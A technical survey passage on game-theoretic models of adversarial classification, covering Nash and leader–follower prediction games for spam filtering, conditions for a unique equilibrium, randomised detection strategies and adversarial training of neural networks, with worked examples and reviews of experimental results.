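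Brückner and colleagues also have some evidence for their view that the zero-sum assumption is too pessimistic. They trained several filters on old emails and tested them on later mail from four collections, each split into 20 periods. One was a worst-case filter, which assumes that the spammer deletes the words whose loss hurts the filter most, up to 25 per message. It did significantly better than their equilibrium filter, Nash logistic regression, in 5 of the 80 periods and significantly worse in 57. But the worst-case filter allows only for deleted words, while the equilibrium filter also allows for added ones, so the comparison doesn't test the worst-case assumption alone.

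In some static models, the two sides' interests are exactly opposed. In Farokhi's (2019) *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Adversarial Linear Support Vector Classification*, the adversary maximises the share of harmful inputs that get through, and the classifier minimises that share while keeping its error rate on harmless inputs below a fixed limit. The adversary has a budget for changes instead of a penalty for each change, so it will use the whole budget for even a tiny gain. An adversary penalised for each change would stop when the gain from further changes no longer justified the penalty.

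### The prediction game

In the game of Brückner and colleagues, the provider has $n$ training emails $x_1, \dots, x_n$ with labels $y_i$, which are +1 for spam and −1 for legitimate mail. It chooses a vector of weights $w$, one for each feature, and blocks an email if its score $w \cdot x$ is positive. The senders, whom the model treats as one player, choose a changed version $x_i'$ of each email. Both sides minimise costs:

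$$\theta_C(w, x') = \sum_{i=1}^n c_{C,i}\,\ell_C(w \cdot x_i',\, y_i) + \rho_C\,\Omega_C(w),$$

$$\theta_A(w, x') = \sum_{i=1}^n c_{A,i}\,\ell_A(w \cdot x_i',\, y_i) + \rho_A\,\Omega_A(x, x').$$

In each formula, the sum is the player's loss from the filter's scores. The factors $c_{C,i}$ and $c_{A,i}$ set how much email $i$ matters to each side, and each side's factors add up to 1. The last term is a regulariser, a penalty for extreme choices. $\Omega_C$ penalises large weights, which tend to fit the training emails too closely, and $\Omega_A$ penalises changes to the emails. The parameters $\rho_C$ and $\rho_A$ set the size of these penalties, so a high $\rho_A$ means a large penalty for changing a message. The changed versions of the training emails represent the kind of mail the provider will receive in future, though it doesn't expect to receive the training emails themselves again.

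Nash logistic regression is the version of this game with the losses

$$\ell_C(z, y) = \ln(1 + e^{-yz}), \qquad \ell_A(z, y) = \ln(1 + e^{z}),$$

where $z$ is the score. The regularisers are half the squared length of $w$ and half the average squared distance between the original and changed emails. The senders always want a low score. The provider wants a high score for spam but a low one for legitimate mail, for which the two losses are identical. The game is therefore partly one of common interest.

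Although the senders can change legitimate mail in this model, they hardly do so in equilibrium. On mail from a commercial provider, they added an average of 22.5 words to each spam message and deleted 31.2, but added only 0.7 words to each legitimate message and deleted 1.0. Most legitimate mail already has a low score, so its senders have little to gain from changing it.

### When it is rational to play the equilibrium

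Brückner and colleagues consider it rational to play an equilibrium only if the players move simultaneously, both know the costs and options, each minimises its own cost, and the game has a single equilibrium. Their experiments show how difficult some of these conditions are to meet.

The provider, for example, has to know $\rho_A$, the senders' penalty for changing their messages. Brückner and colleagues tried to estimate it by training filters on the 2,000 oldest emails in a collection and comparing them on the next 2,000. Changing $\rho_A$ made almost no difference on the second set, though it mattered more on later mail. They concluded that $\rho_A$ is hard to estimate without labelled examples of the future mail or other knowledge of the senders, and set it to 8 for the remaining tests.

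They also tested what happens if the senders do not play the equilibrium. The table adds Nash logistic regression to the earlier test of an ordinary filter (logistic regression) on unaltered and altered mail. The simulated sender used its equilibrium strategy to alter the mail, and the scores are again F-measures. The last column, calculated from these scores, gives the probability of altered mail at which the two filters have the same expected score.

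| Collection | Unaltered: ordinary | Unaltered: Nash | Altered: ordinary | Altered: Nash | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial provider | 0.957 | 0.924 | 0.912 | 0.925 | 72% |
| Private | 0.961 | 0.944 | 0.903 | 0.912 | 65% |
| Mailing lists | 0.987 | 0.984 | 0.958 | 0.976 | 14% |
| TREC 2007, a public spam collection | 0.980 | 0.979 | 0.955 | 0.961 | 14% |

The commercial provider would prefer the equilibrium filter only if it were fairly confident that senders alter their mail as the model predicts, whereas a modest suspicion would be enough for mailing lists.

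### Why two equilibria are dangerous

Players who choose strategies from different equilibria can both do badly, even in Nash logistic regression with one spam email and one feature. Suppose the feature measures how much sales language the email contains, and its original value is 4.5. Let $\rho_C = 0.01$ and $\rho_A = 1$, so the provider is penalized only slightly for using a large weight. This game has three equilibria. In one, the provider uses a weight of 5.26 and the spammer cuts the sales language to 0.27. In another, the provider uses a weight of 1.87 and the spammer cuts it only to 2.64. The third lies between them. The table gives each side's cost, with the provider's first.

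| | Sales language cut to 0.27 | Sales language cut to 2.64 |
|---|---|---|
| **Weight 5.26** | 0.36, 10.6 | 0.14, 15.6 |
| **Weight 1.87** | 0.49, 9.9 | 0.02, 6.7 |

Both sides prefer the equilibrium in the bottom right cell, but they have no way to agree on it. If the provider plays 5.26 while the spammer plays 2.64, the spammer's cost is 15.6, higher than in either equilibrium. If both switch to their moves from the other equilibrium, the provider's cost is 0.49, which is also higher than in either.

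### When there is exactly one equilibrium

An equilibrium exists if the losses are convex and smooth, the regularisers are smooth and strongly convex (they curve upwards everywhere by at least some fixed amount), and each side chooses from a closed, bounded, convex set. A loss that counts mistakes doesn't meet these conditions because it jumps from 0 to 1 at the threshold, which is why logistic regression uses a smooth curve instead.

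Features that record only whether a word is present also violate the conditions, because they cannot take values between 0 and 1. A modeller can allow intermediate values, but this gives the senders more options than they really have. According to Brückner and colleagues, the resulting filter will typically be more defensive than the best one but less defensive than a worst-case filter.

To guarantee a single equilibrium, they add three conditions. The two losses must have the same curvature at every score:

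$$\ell_C''(z, y) = \ell_A''(z, y).$$

There must also be enough regularisation between the two players:

$$\rho_C\,\rho_A > \frac{\tau^2}{\lambda_C\,\lambda_A} \sum_{i=1}^n c_{C,i}\,c_{A,i}.$$

Here $\lambda_C$ and $\lambda_A$ are the smallest curvatures of the two regularisers, and $\tau$ is the largest possible absolute value of the average of the two losses' slopes. The remaining condition is that either each email matters equally to both sides, or the penalty for changing one email does not depend on changes to the others.

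Brückner and colleagues call the requirement of equal curvature a crucial restriction. The two logistic losses meet it because both have the second derivative $e^z/(1+e^z)^2$. Their slopes lie between −1 and 1, so $\tau$ is below 1. $\tau$ comes closest to 1 on legitimate mail, where both sides want a low score and the slopes have the same sign, while on spam the slopes partly cancel.

For this game $\lambda_C = 1$ and $\lambda_A = 1/n$. If all emails have equal weight, each $c$ is $1/n$ and the sum is $n \times 1/n^2 = 1/n$. The right-hand side then equals $\tau^2$, which is below 1, so there is exactly one equilibrium whenever

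$$\rho_C\,\rho_A \ge 1.$$

With $\rho_A = 8$, for example, the provider needs $\rho_C \ge 0.125$. If messages became easier to change and $\rho_A$ fell to 2, the provider would need $\rho_C \ge 0.5$. A provider that expects large changes in the emails it receives therefore has to rely less on the details of its training emails.

The condition is sufficient but not necessary. In the example with one spam email, the product was 0.01. With one email and one feature, extra equilibria appear only when the product falls below about 0.02, whatever the email's original value.

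#### Why the proof works

Let $a$ be a pair of choices, one by each player, and let $g(a)$ list the slopes of each player's cost with respect to that player's own choice. (If emails matter differently to the two sides, the proof also weights these slopes.) At an equilibrium $a$, no player can reduce their cost by moving towards any other allowed choice, so $g(a) \cdot (b - a) \ge 0$ for every other pair $b$. If $b$ is an equilibrium too, then $g(b) \cdot (a - b) \ge 0$. Adding the two inequalities gives

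$$\big(g(a) - g(b)\big) \cdot (a - b) \le 0.$$

So there can be only one equilibrium if this product is positive for every two different pairs. This holds if the matrix $J$ of derivatives of $g$ is positive definite, meaning that $v^\top J v > 0$ for every nonzero vector $v$.

Brückner and colleagues split $J$ into three parts. One contains the curvature of the losses, and it cannot make $v^\top J v$ negative if both losses have the same curvature. Another contains whatever curvature the regularisers have beyond their minimum, and it cannot do so either. The last part sets the regularisers' minimum curvature against the slopes of the losses. It behaves like the matrix

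$$\begin{pmatrix} \rho_C\lambda_C & s \\ s & \rho_A\lambda_A \end{pmatrix},$$

where $s$ combines the slopes for all the emails. This matrix is positive definite exactly when $\rho_C\lambda_C\,\rho_A\lambda_A > s^2$, which is why the condition involves the product of the two regularisation parameters. One player can make up for the other's weak regularisation.

An earlier uniqueness theorem, which Brückner and Scheffer published in 2009, had a flawed proof. It split $J$ into two matrices, showed that the eigenvalues of each had positive real parts, and concluded that the same was true of their sum. That does not follow. For example,

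$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 4 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 4 & 1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 4 \\ 4 & 2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Both matrices on the left have 1 as their only eigenvalue, but their sum has eigenvalues 6 and −2. Kanzow found the flaw, and the 2012 paper replaced the theorem with the conditions above.

### Do restarts find the same equilibrium?

The 2012 paper gives two methods that avoid the cycling of repeated best responses. The first calculates both best responses but moves only part of the way towards them, choosing a step that reduces the total improvement the players could still make by switching, which is zero at an equilibrium. The second, extragradient descent, takes a trial step down the slopes of the players' objective functions, measures the slopes there, and uses them to take the real step. Both are slow, with the first taking up to 150 times as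 long as training the corresponding ordinary filter and the second often needing several thousand steps.

Brückner and colleagues used both methods to test the uniqueness condition. They drew 400 emails at random, ran extragradient descent from a random starting point, then ran the other method on the same emails from a different starting point. They did this ten times for each setting of the two parameters.

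When $\rho_C\rho_A$ was 1 or 2, the two methods always found the same equilibrium, to within numerical accuracy. They also agreed every time when the product was too small by a factor of 2 or 4. With larger violations, some runs did not converge and others began to approach different equilibria. (The factors for these failures are 8 and 16 in the paper's text, but 16 and 64 in its plot legend.) The equilibrium filter was never the same as ordinary logistic regression.

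Even if every restart reaches the same equilibrium, there may be another that the methods are unlikely to find, as Brückner and colleagues acknowledge. But if two runs converge fully to different equilibria, the game fails the condition of having a single equilibrium, and the provider has no good reason to expect the spammer to play either one.

More regularisation would restore the guarantee, but Rota Bulò, Biggio and colleagues (2016) argue in *Randomized Prediction Games for Adversarial Machine Learning* that it can be counterproductive. Raising $\rho_A$ makes the simulated spammer's changes smaller, so the filter is trained against a weaker attack than it may face. Raising $\rho_C$ makes the filter itself less flexible. In either case, the filter's boundary around legitimate mail may become looser, which makes the filter easier to evade.

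### Equilibria in mixed strategies

If the classifier can assign any label to each input, instead of choosing a vector of weights, the game usually has no equilibrium in which both sides make fixed choices.

Dritsoula and colleagues solve a game of this kind. With probability $p$ a user is an attacker, who chooses a behaviour with reward $r$ and loses $c_d$ if detected. Otherwise the user is honest and shows each behaviour with a known probability $P_N$. The defender loses whatever the attacker gains, and also loses $c_{fa}$ for each honest user it flags. Because the attacker keeps the reward even when detected, the model suits a malicious app that collects personal data before the app store removes it.

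The threshold rules that they found sufficient flag every behaviour whose reward to an attacker is at or above some level, and the defender chooses the level at random. Suppose the possible rewards are $r_1 < r_2 < \dots$ and the defender sets the threshold at $r_i$ with probability $\beta_i$. Moving from $r_{i-1}$ to $r_i$ earns the attacker $r_i - r_{i-1}$ more but raises the probability of detection by $\beta_i$. An attacker who uses both must find them equally good, so

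$$\beta_i = \frac{r_i - r_{i-1}}{c_d}.$$

The defender must likewise be indifferent between flagging a behaviour and ignoring it. If the attacker uses reward $r_i$ with probability $\alpha_i$, the expected gain from catching attackers has to equal the expected loss from false alarms:

$$p\,c_d\,\alpha_i = (1-p)\,c_{fa}\,P_N(r_i), \qquad\text{so}\qquad \alpha_i = \frac{1-p}{p}\,\frac{c_{fa}}{c_d}\,P_N(r_i).$$

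The attacker therefore copies honest users, but only in the most rewarding behaviours. The formulas can differ at the ends of the range, where the probabilities must be adjusted to sum to 1. To find every equilibrium, Dritsoula and colleagues' algorithm tries each possible starting point for the range and keeps those that give the defender the highest guaranteed payoff.

In one of their numerical examples, a user can access a server up to 100 times, and each access is worth 1 to an attacker. Honest users access it 20 times on average, following a binomial distribution. One user in five is an attacker, detection costs the attacker 120, and a false alarm costs the defender 140. The formulas then give this equilibrium:

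- The defender flags nobody with probability 36%. Otherwise it picks a threshold between 24 and 100 accesses, each with probability 1/120.
- The attacker accesses the server at least 23 times, usually not many more, and earns 23 on average after the cost of detection.

The defender flags only about 0.5% of honest users and 2% of attackers. It still benefits a great deal, because an attacker would access the server 100 times if there were no detection. The share of attackers caught therefore greatly understates the classifier's value.

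#### Several equilibria without the danger

This game can also have several equilibria, but the defender loses nothing if the two sides play strategies from different ones. Like the 2004 game with free measurement, it has the same equilibria as a zero-sum game, in this case because the penalty for false alarms depends only on the defender's choice. The defender therefore gets the same payoff in every equilibrium, and each of its equilibrium strategies guarantees at least that payoff whatever the attacker does. The attacker's payoff can differ between equilibria.

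Lin and colleagues similarly prove that, in their game of sensors and routes, the defender's mixed strategy in any equilibrium also minimizes the highest payoff the attacker can get. In such games, the defender has a reason to play the equilibrium strategy even without believing that the attacker will do the same.

Dritsoula and colleagues also conclude that a classifier with a fixed shape, such as the straight boundary of logistic regression, is suboptimal unless the attacker's reward has the same shape. In their game, the defender should combine features according to their value to the attacker. The defender must therefore know the reward for every behaviour and the cost of detection.

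#### Randomising the prediction game

Rota Bulò and colleagues add randomness to the game of Brückner and colleagues. In their main version, the provider chooses a mean and a standard deviation for each weight, then draws the weights from normal distributions. The adversary does the same for the features of each training input, harmful or harmless. Each side minimises its expected cost. An equilibrium exists if each side's expected cost is continuous and is quasi-convex in that side's own choice, meaning that it never rises and then falls along a straight line between two choices.

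This is a narrower kind of randomisation than a general mixed strategy. At equilibrium, neither side can gain by choosing different means or standard deviations, but one might still gain by using a different kind of distribution.

Their game isn't guaranteed to have a single equilibrium, because they leave the classifier's threshold unregularised. They accept this and test the classifier against attackers who don't play the equilibrium, but know the classifier exactly and make the most damaging change within a fixed limit. One test used images of handwritten digits, with the classifier set to flag 1% of harmless images. As the attacks grew stronger, the randomised classifier did about as well as the equilibrium classifier of Brückner and colleagues at telling 1s from 3s, and about as well as a worst-case classifier at telling 6s from 7s. On the second task, the worst-case classifier was more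 robust than the non-randomised equilibrium classifier. Playing a static equilibrium therefore doesn't guarantee good performance against an attacker who can see the classifier.

A defender can also randomise whether to defend at all. In *When Should You Defend Your Classifier* (2021), the adversary decides whether to attack and the defender decides whether to use a countermeasure. Under certain conditions, both sides randomise in the only equilibrium, and the attack succeeds just often enough that the adversary is indifferent between attacking and not attacking.

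### Signs that the static model is wrong

A provider should look for evidence that spammers have probed its filter, as well as checking whether restarting the solver gives different solutions. Brückner and colleagues recommend a leader–follower model if the senders can find out about the filter before they commit to their messages.

A provider that picks its filter at random can detect whether the spammer is testing the filter before sending. In the earlier example with two filters, suppose the provider draws a filter each morning and the broad one runs on 70% of days. If the spammer can't see the draw, about 40% of spam should be disguised whichever filter is running. If the spammer tests the filter first, all spam is disguised on days with the narrow filter and none on days with the broad one, so the overall share is 30%. That share might not look suspicious, so the provider has to compare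 narrow-filter days with broad-filter days.

With a fixed filter, probing is harder to notice. In the game of Brückner and colleagues, the senders' changes at equilibrium are already their best response to the provider's filter, so a spammer who discovers the filter has no reason to do anything different. The provider's results stay the same, but it misses the chance to choose a filter that would lead the spammer to respond more favourably. To check for probing, the provider could run a slightly different filter on a random group of accounts and see whether the spam sent to that group begins to differ.

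A defence that works well at first and then fades suggests a different mistake, assuming that the attacker already knew about it. Dritsoula and colleagues simulate a defender who adds a second feature, the proportion of a user's connections that fail. The defender's payoff rises while the attacker is unaware of the new feature and falls once the attacker finds out. When both sides play the new equilibrium, the defender still does better than with one feature, but by much less than at first. A provider that measured the benefit of a new feature in its first weeks would therefore overestimate its lasting value.

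## Solving the game when the adversary sees the deployed classifier

A spammer who can test a filter before writing is the follower in a leader–follower game, so the provider has to choose its filter with the spammer's response in mind. Brückner and Scheffer solved a game of this kind in 2011. As in the static prediction game, the provider chooses a vector of weights $w$, the senders turn each training email $x_i$ into $x_i'$, and each side minimises its loss plus a penalty. The only difference is that the senders see $w$ before changing their emails.

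Brückner and Scheffer argue that a leader needs to assume less about the senders than a Nash player does. The leader doesn't have to assume that the game has a single equilibrium or that the senders will find it, only that they will minimise their own cost once they see the filter. It still has to know what that cost is. The review *Adversarial Machine Learning* points out that the 2011 game gives the leader perfect information about the senders' costs and options.

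### A problem inside a problem

Backward induction solves a dynamic game from the last move to the first. Here the provider works out how the senders would respond to each possible filter, then picks the filter with the best result. With $\theta_C$ and $\theta_A$ for the two sides' costs, as before, the senders' best responses to $w$ and the provider's choice are

$$R(w) = \arg\min_{x'}\, \theta_A(w, x'), \qquad w^* \in \arg\min_{w}\, \max_{x' \in R(w)} \theta_C(w, x').$$

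The maximum matters only if the senders have several equally good responses. The provider then prepares for the one that is worst for it. This is more cautious than the usual convention, in which the follower breaks ties in the leader's favour.

Mathematicians call this a bilevel program, because one optimisation problem contains another. To evaluate a single candidate filter, the provider has to solve the senders' entire problem. Bilevel programs are NP-hard even if every cost and constraint is linear. According to Brückner and Scheffer, the main difficulty comes from limits on what an email can look like, which mean that the senders' response may not change smoothly with $w$. The provider therefore can't simply follow the slope of its cost to a better filter. General methods exist, but they work only on small problems and don't always converge.

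### Replacing the inner problem with one equation per email

Brückner and Scheffer's theorem removes the inner problem under three conditions:

- The senders' loss $\ell_A$ is convex and smooth in the score that the filter gives an email.
- The penalties are the squared ones from Nash logistic regression.
- Every combination of feature values corresponds to some email that a sender could write.

Suppose the provider has fixed $w$. The senders' cost for each email is then a convex loss plus a penalty that curves upwards everywhere, so it has exactly one minimum and there are no ties. At this minimum the derivative is zero:

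$$c_{A,i}\,\ell_A'(w \cdot x_i',\, y_i)\,w + \frac{\rho_A}{n}\,(x_i' - x_i) = 0.$$

The change $x_i' - x_i$ is therefore a multiple of $w$. If that multiple is $t_i$, the email becomes $x_i + t_i w$ and its score becomes $w \cdot x_i + t_i\lVert w\rVert^2$. The provider's problem is now

$$\min_{w,\,t}\; \sum_{i=1}^n c_{C,i}\,\ell_C\big(w \cdot x_i + t_i \lVert w\rVert^2,\, y_i\big) + \frac{\rho_C}{2}\lVert w\rVert^2$$

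$$\text{subject to}\quad t_i = -\frac{n\,c_{A,i}}{\rho_A}\,\ell_A'\big(w \cdot x_i + t_i\lVert w\rVert^2,\, y_i\big) \text{ for each } i.$$

One of the collections in the 2011 study has 541,713 features, but for 400 training emails the provider needs only 400 numbers $t_i$ to describe the senders' response.

The new problem is still not convex. If the losses are smooth enough, standard software can efficiently find a filter that no small adjustment would improve, but a very different filter might be better.

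Wei, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Complexity Algorithm for Stackelberg Prediction Games with Global Optimality*, study a version in which the best filter overall can be found. Both sides have squared losses, and the sender of each email has a target score $s_i$. If $\gamma$ is the senders' penalty for changes and $\alpha = \lVert w\rVert^2/\gamma$, the email's score after the response is

$$\frac{w \cdot x_i + \alpha\, s_i}{1 + \alpha},$$

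a weighted average of the original score and the target. For example, a message with a score of 2 and a target of −1 ends up at 1 if $\alpha = 0.5$, and at 0 if changes are four times cheaper and $\alpha = 2$. A change of variables then turns the game into a least-squares problem over vectors of length 1, which can be solved to the global optimum. Earlier methods also found this optimum, but Wei and colleagues' algorithm is much faster, particularly when there are many features and most are zero. The drawback is that a squared loss also penalises scores below the target. A spammer whose message already scores −2 would raise it towards −1, which no real spammer would do.

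Another approach is to minimize the leader's loss by gradient descent. *Gradient Methods for Solving Stackelberg Games* (2019) does this for a learner that predicts a numerical value from wine data that an adversary alters. Confusingly, the paper labels the learner that moves first "Nash".

### What the senders' loss implies about their response

In the simplest version of the 2011 game, the senders' loss is the score itself. Its slope is always 1, so if all emails have equal weight, $t_i = -1/\rho_A$ for every email. Each email then shifts by $-w/\rho_A$, and its score falls by $\lVert w\rVert^2/\rho_A$, regardless of its content.

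Larger weights therefore lead to larger changes. Suppose a filter has weights of 2 and 1 for two words, a spam message contains only the first word, and $\rho_A = 10$. The message's score is 2, and the spammer lowers it by $(2^2 + 1^2)/10 = 0.5$.

| Weights | Original score | Reduction by the spammer | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 1 | 2 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 4 and 2 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 8 and 4 | 8 | 8 | 0 |

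The original score grows in proportion to the weights, but the reduction grows with their square. So beyond a certain point, a provider that puts more weight on suspicious words gives altered spam a lower score.

If the provider uses the loss of a support vector machine, a standard classifier trained to keep both classes at least a fixed distance from its boundary, the game reduces to a known variant of that classifier with uneven margins. Training spam then has to score above $1 + \lVert w\rVert^2/\rho_A$ instead of 1, to leave room for the expected reduction. Legitimate mail has to score below $-1 + \lVert w\rVert^2/\rho_A$, because the linear loss implies that its senders lower their scores just as much. This is crude, since a provider that could also adjust the filter's threshold freely could lower it by the same amount and keep the weights of an ordinary filter.

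The senders' logistic loss from the static game is more realistic, because its slope is close to 1 for high scores but close to 0 for low ones. With the first pair of weights, the spam message's score falls by about 0.41, while a legitimate message's score of −2 falls by only 0.06. As in the static game, Brückner and Scheffer's simulated senders changed spam far more than legitimate mail. At $\rho_A = 4$, they made about 32 changes to each spam message and 3 to each legitimate one on average. At $\rho_A = 64$, they still made about 16 changes to each spam message but almost none to legitimate mail.

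The theorem's third condition fails for features that record only whether a word is present, as do the conditions of the static game. In the example above, the altered message would need a value of 0.8 for the first word and −0.1 for the second, but such features can only be 0 or 1. Li and Vorobeychik (2018), in *Evasion-Robust Classification on Binary Domains*, object that spam and malware filters typically use such features.

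### A game with one weight

A game with a single weight is enough to show how leading differs from playing a Nash equilibrium. A spam message has one feature, $z$, which is 1 before the spammer changes it. The provider chooses its weight, $w$, so the message's score is $wz$. The provider wants a high score but pays a penalty for a large weight, and the spammer wants a low score but pays a penalty for changing the message. Both minimise their costs:

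$$\theta_C = -wz + \tfrac{1}{2}w^2, \qquad \theta_A = wz + \tfrac{3}{2}(z - 1)^2.$$

The spammer's best response to a weight $w$ is $z(w) = 1 - w/3$, and the provider's best response to a message $z$ is $w = z$. The result of the game depends on which of four assumptions we make about what each player knows. The provider's best result is the lowest cost, −0.30.

| | $w$ | $z$ | Provider's cost | Spammer's cost |
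|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provider is unaware, spammer responds | 1 | 0.667 | −0.167 | 0.833 |
| Neither sees the other's choice (Nash) | 0.75 | 0.75 | −0.281 | 0.656 |
| Provider leads | 0.6 | 0.8 | −0.30 | 0.54 |
| Spammer leads | 0.6 | 0.6 | −0.18 | 0.60 |

The unaware provider sets its weight for the original message, $z = 1$. In the Nash equilibrium, the provider takes the altered message as fixed and sets the derivative of its cost to zero:

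$$-z + w = 0.$$

A provider that leads knows that the message depends on the weight. Its cost is $-w\,z(w) + \tfrac{1}{2}w^2$, and the derivative has an extra term:

$$-z(w) - w\,z'(w) + w = 0, \qquad z'(w) = -\tfrac{1}{3}.$$

The extra term, $-w\,z'(w)$, measures how much the provider loses because a heavier weight makes the spammer change the message more. At the Nash weight of 0.75, this term is 0.25 and the other two cancel, so the provider's cost rises with the weight. The provider can lower its cost by reducing the weight until the whole expression is zero, at $w = 0.6$.

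The spammer gains from this too, because a lower weight gives it less to evade. Its loss is 0.54 when the provider leads and 0.60 when it leads itself, so it prefers to follow. Randomising would not help the provider here as it did in the game with two filters, because the spammer's best response depends only on the average weight, and varying the weight around that average would raise the provider's penalty.

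The provider's gain from leading depends on how hard messages are to change. Let $\kappa$ be the spammer's penalty for changes, which is 3 in the table. The Nash weight is $\kappa/(\kappa+1)$ and the leader's weight is $\kappa/(\kappa+2)$.

| $\kappa$ | Unaware provider's cost | Nash provider's cost | Leading provider's cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | −0.125 | −0.167 |
| 3 | −0.167 | −0.281 | −0.300 |
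| 30 | −0.4667 | −0.4683 | −0.4688 |

When the spammer can make changes easily, the order of moves makes a noticeable difference, but a much smaller one than whether the provider takes the spammer into account at all. Neither matters much when changes are hard to make.

### Leading and Nash filters on real spam

Brückner and Scheffer compared these approaches on the same four email collections as in the 2012 paper on the static game. For each collection, they trained each filter on 200 spam and 200 legitimate messages drawn from the 4,000 oldest emails, and repeated the draw 20 times. They then tested the filters on the later mail, divided into 20 consecutive periods, which gave 80 comparisons between any two methods. The table shows how often the method in each row was significantly better and how often significantly worse, at the 5% level.

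| | Plain support vector machine | Logistic regression | Nash logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash logistic regression | 72:0 | 72:0 | – |
| Leader–follower, logistic loss | 69:6 | 57:5 | 16:14 |
| Leader–follower, linear loss | 54:6 | 48:6 | 17:33 |
| Leader–follower, worst case | 50:8 | 29:0 | 2:57 |

Brückner and Scheffer emphasise that the leader–follower model with logistic loss won more often than it lost against every other method. But its record against the Nash filter was 16 wins to 14, about what chance would produce, with no significant difference in the other 50 periods. The Nash filter also had a better record than the leader–follower model against the two ordinary filters, and never lost to either.

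The comparison between the Nash filter and the logistic leader–follower filter is the most informative about the effect of move order, because each side has the same loss in both. Their penalties can still differ, because Brückner and Scheffer tuned them separately for each method. The assumption about what the senders want seems to have mattered more than move order. Among the leader–follower models, the logistic loss beat the linear one by 23 to 10 and the worst-case one by 48 to 9.

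The emails in these collections came from senders who had never encountered any of the tested filters and so could not respond to them. The results therefore don't show that the order of moves is unimportant in spam filtering, because a leader gains only by changing what the follower does. In the one-weight game, if the spammer sends $z = 0.75$ whatever the provider does, the leader's weight of 0.6 gives the provider a cost of −0.27, slightly worse than the −0.281 from the Nash weight. The study tests how well each filter handles several months or years of change in spam, whatever the cause, so a near tie is unsurprising. On TREC 2007, which covers only about three months, most of the methods did about equally well.

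The benefit of all the game models also shrank as the training set grew from 50 to 3,200 emails, while the extra computing time increased. A provider with plenty of recent labelled mail may therefore gain little from them, unless senders respond to its filter.

### Tests against an adversary that responds

Li and Vorobeychik, in *Feature Cross-Substitution in Adversarial Classification*, ran the missing test with simulated attackers. Each malicious message has its own sender, who would prefer to send it unchanged. The sender probes the deployed classifier with a limited number of test messages, looking for the least altered version that gets through, and gives up if the change exceeds a set limit. Senders can also replace a word with a similar one, such as "cash" for "money", which counts as a smaller change than it did in earlier models.

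Li and Vorobeychik's classifier also moves first, but it is designed to anticipate these particular senders. It had lower error rates than the linear and logistic models of 2011 on two email collections and a set of internet advertisements. Part of this advantage must come from the design of the test, since the simulated attackers behaved as Li and Vorobeychik's classifier assumes and not as the 2011 models do. All three classifiers move first, so the result is better evidence for modelling the response correctly than for moving first.

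Their method handles yes-or-no features exactly but needs a lot of computation. Even after they grouped the senders into 100 representative attackers, it could handle only dozens of features. In their 2018 paper, Li and Vorobeychik therefore propose a simpler procedure that scales to thousands. The designer trains a classifier, computes the best attack on it, adds the altered messages to the training data and trains again, until no new attacks appear. If the computed attacks are optimal, the final training loss is at least as high as the loss of the best possible leader, so the designer is minimising an upper bound on that loss. In their experiments this worked nearly as well as the exact method, and it still worked fairly well when attackers did not behave as the model assumed.

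Unlike ordinary retraining, Li and Vorobeychik's procedure never discards an old attack. In the "meeting" example, ordinary retraining alternates between two filters, but their procedure would keep both the original and the altered spam. The provider would then have 60 spam and 5 legitimate messages without the word, and at least 60 spam and 35 legitimate messages with it. It would therefore settle on blocking everything, which is the best fixed filter in that example.

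### Adversarial training as a zero-sum game

Designers of neural networks use a leader–follower game whenever they use adversarial training. Changes too small for a person to notice can make a network misclassify an image, and adversarial training tries to prevent this by training the network on altered images. If $\theta$ stands for the network's parameters, $L$ for its loss and $\varepsilon$ for the largest change $\eta$ that the attacker can make, the designer solves

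$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\lVert\eta\rVert \le \varepsilon} L(\theta;\, x + \eta,\, y)\Big].$$

The designer chooses the network first, and the attacker sees it and picks the most damaging change to each image. The game is zero-sum because the designer minimizes the same loss that the attacker maximizes. Gao and colleagues prove that the designer's equilibrium network is the one adversarial training is meant to find. If the loss is the highest score for a wrong class minus the score for the right class, this network also has the highest accuracy under attack of any network with the same structure.

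In a zero-sum game, the extra term in the leader's condition disappears because, at the attacker's best response, a small change in the attack makes no difference to the attacker's payoff, and so none to the designer's. The one-weight game becomes zero-sum if we subtract the spammer's cost of changing the message from the provider's cost. The provider then chooses $w = 0.75$ whether or not it leads. In adversarial training, the designer can likewise compute an attack, treat it as fixed, and adjust the network's parameters to reduce the loss on the attacked images.

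The order of play can still matter for neural networks. *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) shows that the leader–follower and Nash equilibria of a zero-sum game are the same if both orders of play give the same value. The one-weight game meets this condition, but games that use networks with a fixed structure generally don't unless the designer randomises.

Robey, Latorre and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, found a flaw in how designers solve this game. Both sides care about the error rate, but designers replace it with a smooth loss that is never lower than the error, usually the cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class. This replacement works for the designer, because lowering an upper bound on the error also limits the error, but not for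 the attacker, who can raise the bound without causing any error.

For example, suppose a network chooses among ten classes and the attacker can produce one of two results. In the first, the correct class gets a probability of 11% and no other class gets more than 10%, so the network is right, with a cross-entropy of 2.21. In the second, the correct class gets 49% and one wrong class gets 51%, so the network is wrong, with a cross-entropy of only 0.71. An attacker who maximises cross-entropy picks the first result and fails to cause an error, so a designer who trains against such attacks is preparing for a weaker opponent than the real one.

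Robey and colleagues instead have the attacker maximise the highest score of any wrong class minus the score of the correct class, which is positive exactly when the network makes an error. The designer still minimises cross-entropy, so the two sides have different objectives and the game is no longer zero-sum. Brückner and Scheffer rejected the zero-sum model for a different reason, which is that spammers want profit. Robey and colleagues' attacker still wants only errors, and only the formulas used in training differ.

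On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images, ordinary adversarial training reached 46.7% accuracy against a common attack, then fell to 39.9% as training continued. Their method reached 45.7% and ended at 45.4%. Its peak was a percentage point lower, but the designer no longer had to stop training at the right moment. When used to test nine leading trained models, their attack came within 0.2 percentage points of AutoAttack, a much more elaborate combination of four attacks. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) repeats the argument and still describes the zero-sum formulation as ubiquitous.

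Recent evaluations have broken most of the published defences they tested once attackers could adapt to them.

### When nobody knows whether the adversary can see the classifier

A provider often can't tell whether spammers have tested its filter, so it may not know which game it is playing. Security agencies have the same problem. Los Angeles airport has used a leader–follower model to place its checkpoints, and the US Federal Air Marshals have used one to assign marshals to flights, but attackers may study the resulting patterns for weeks or not at all.

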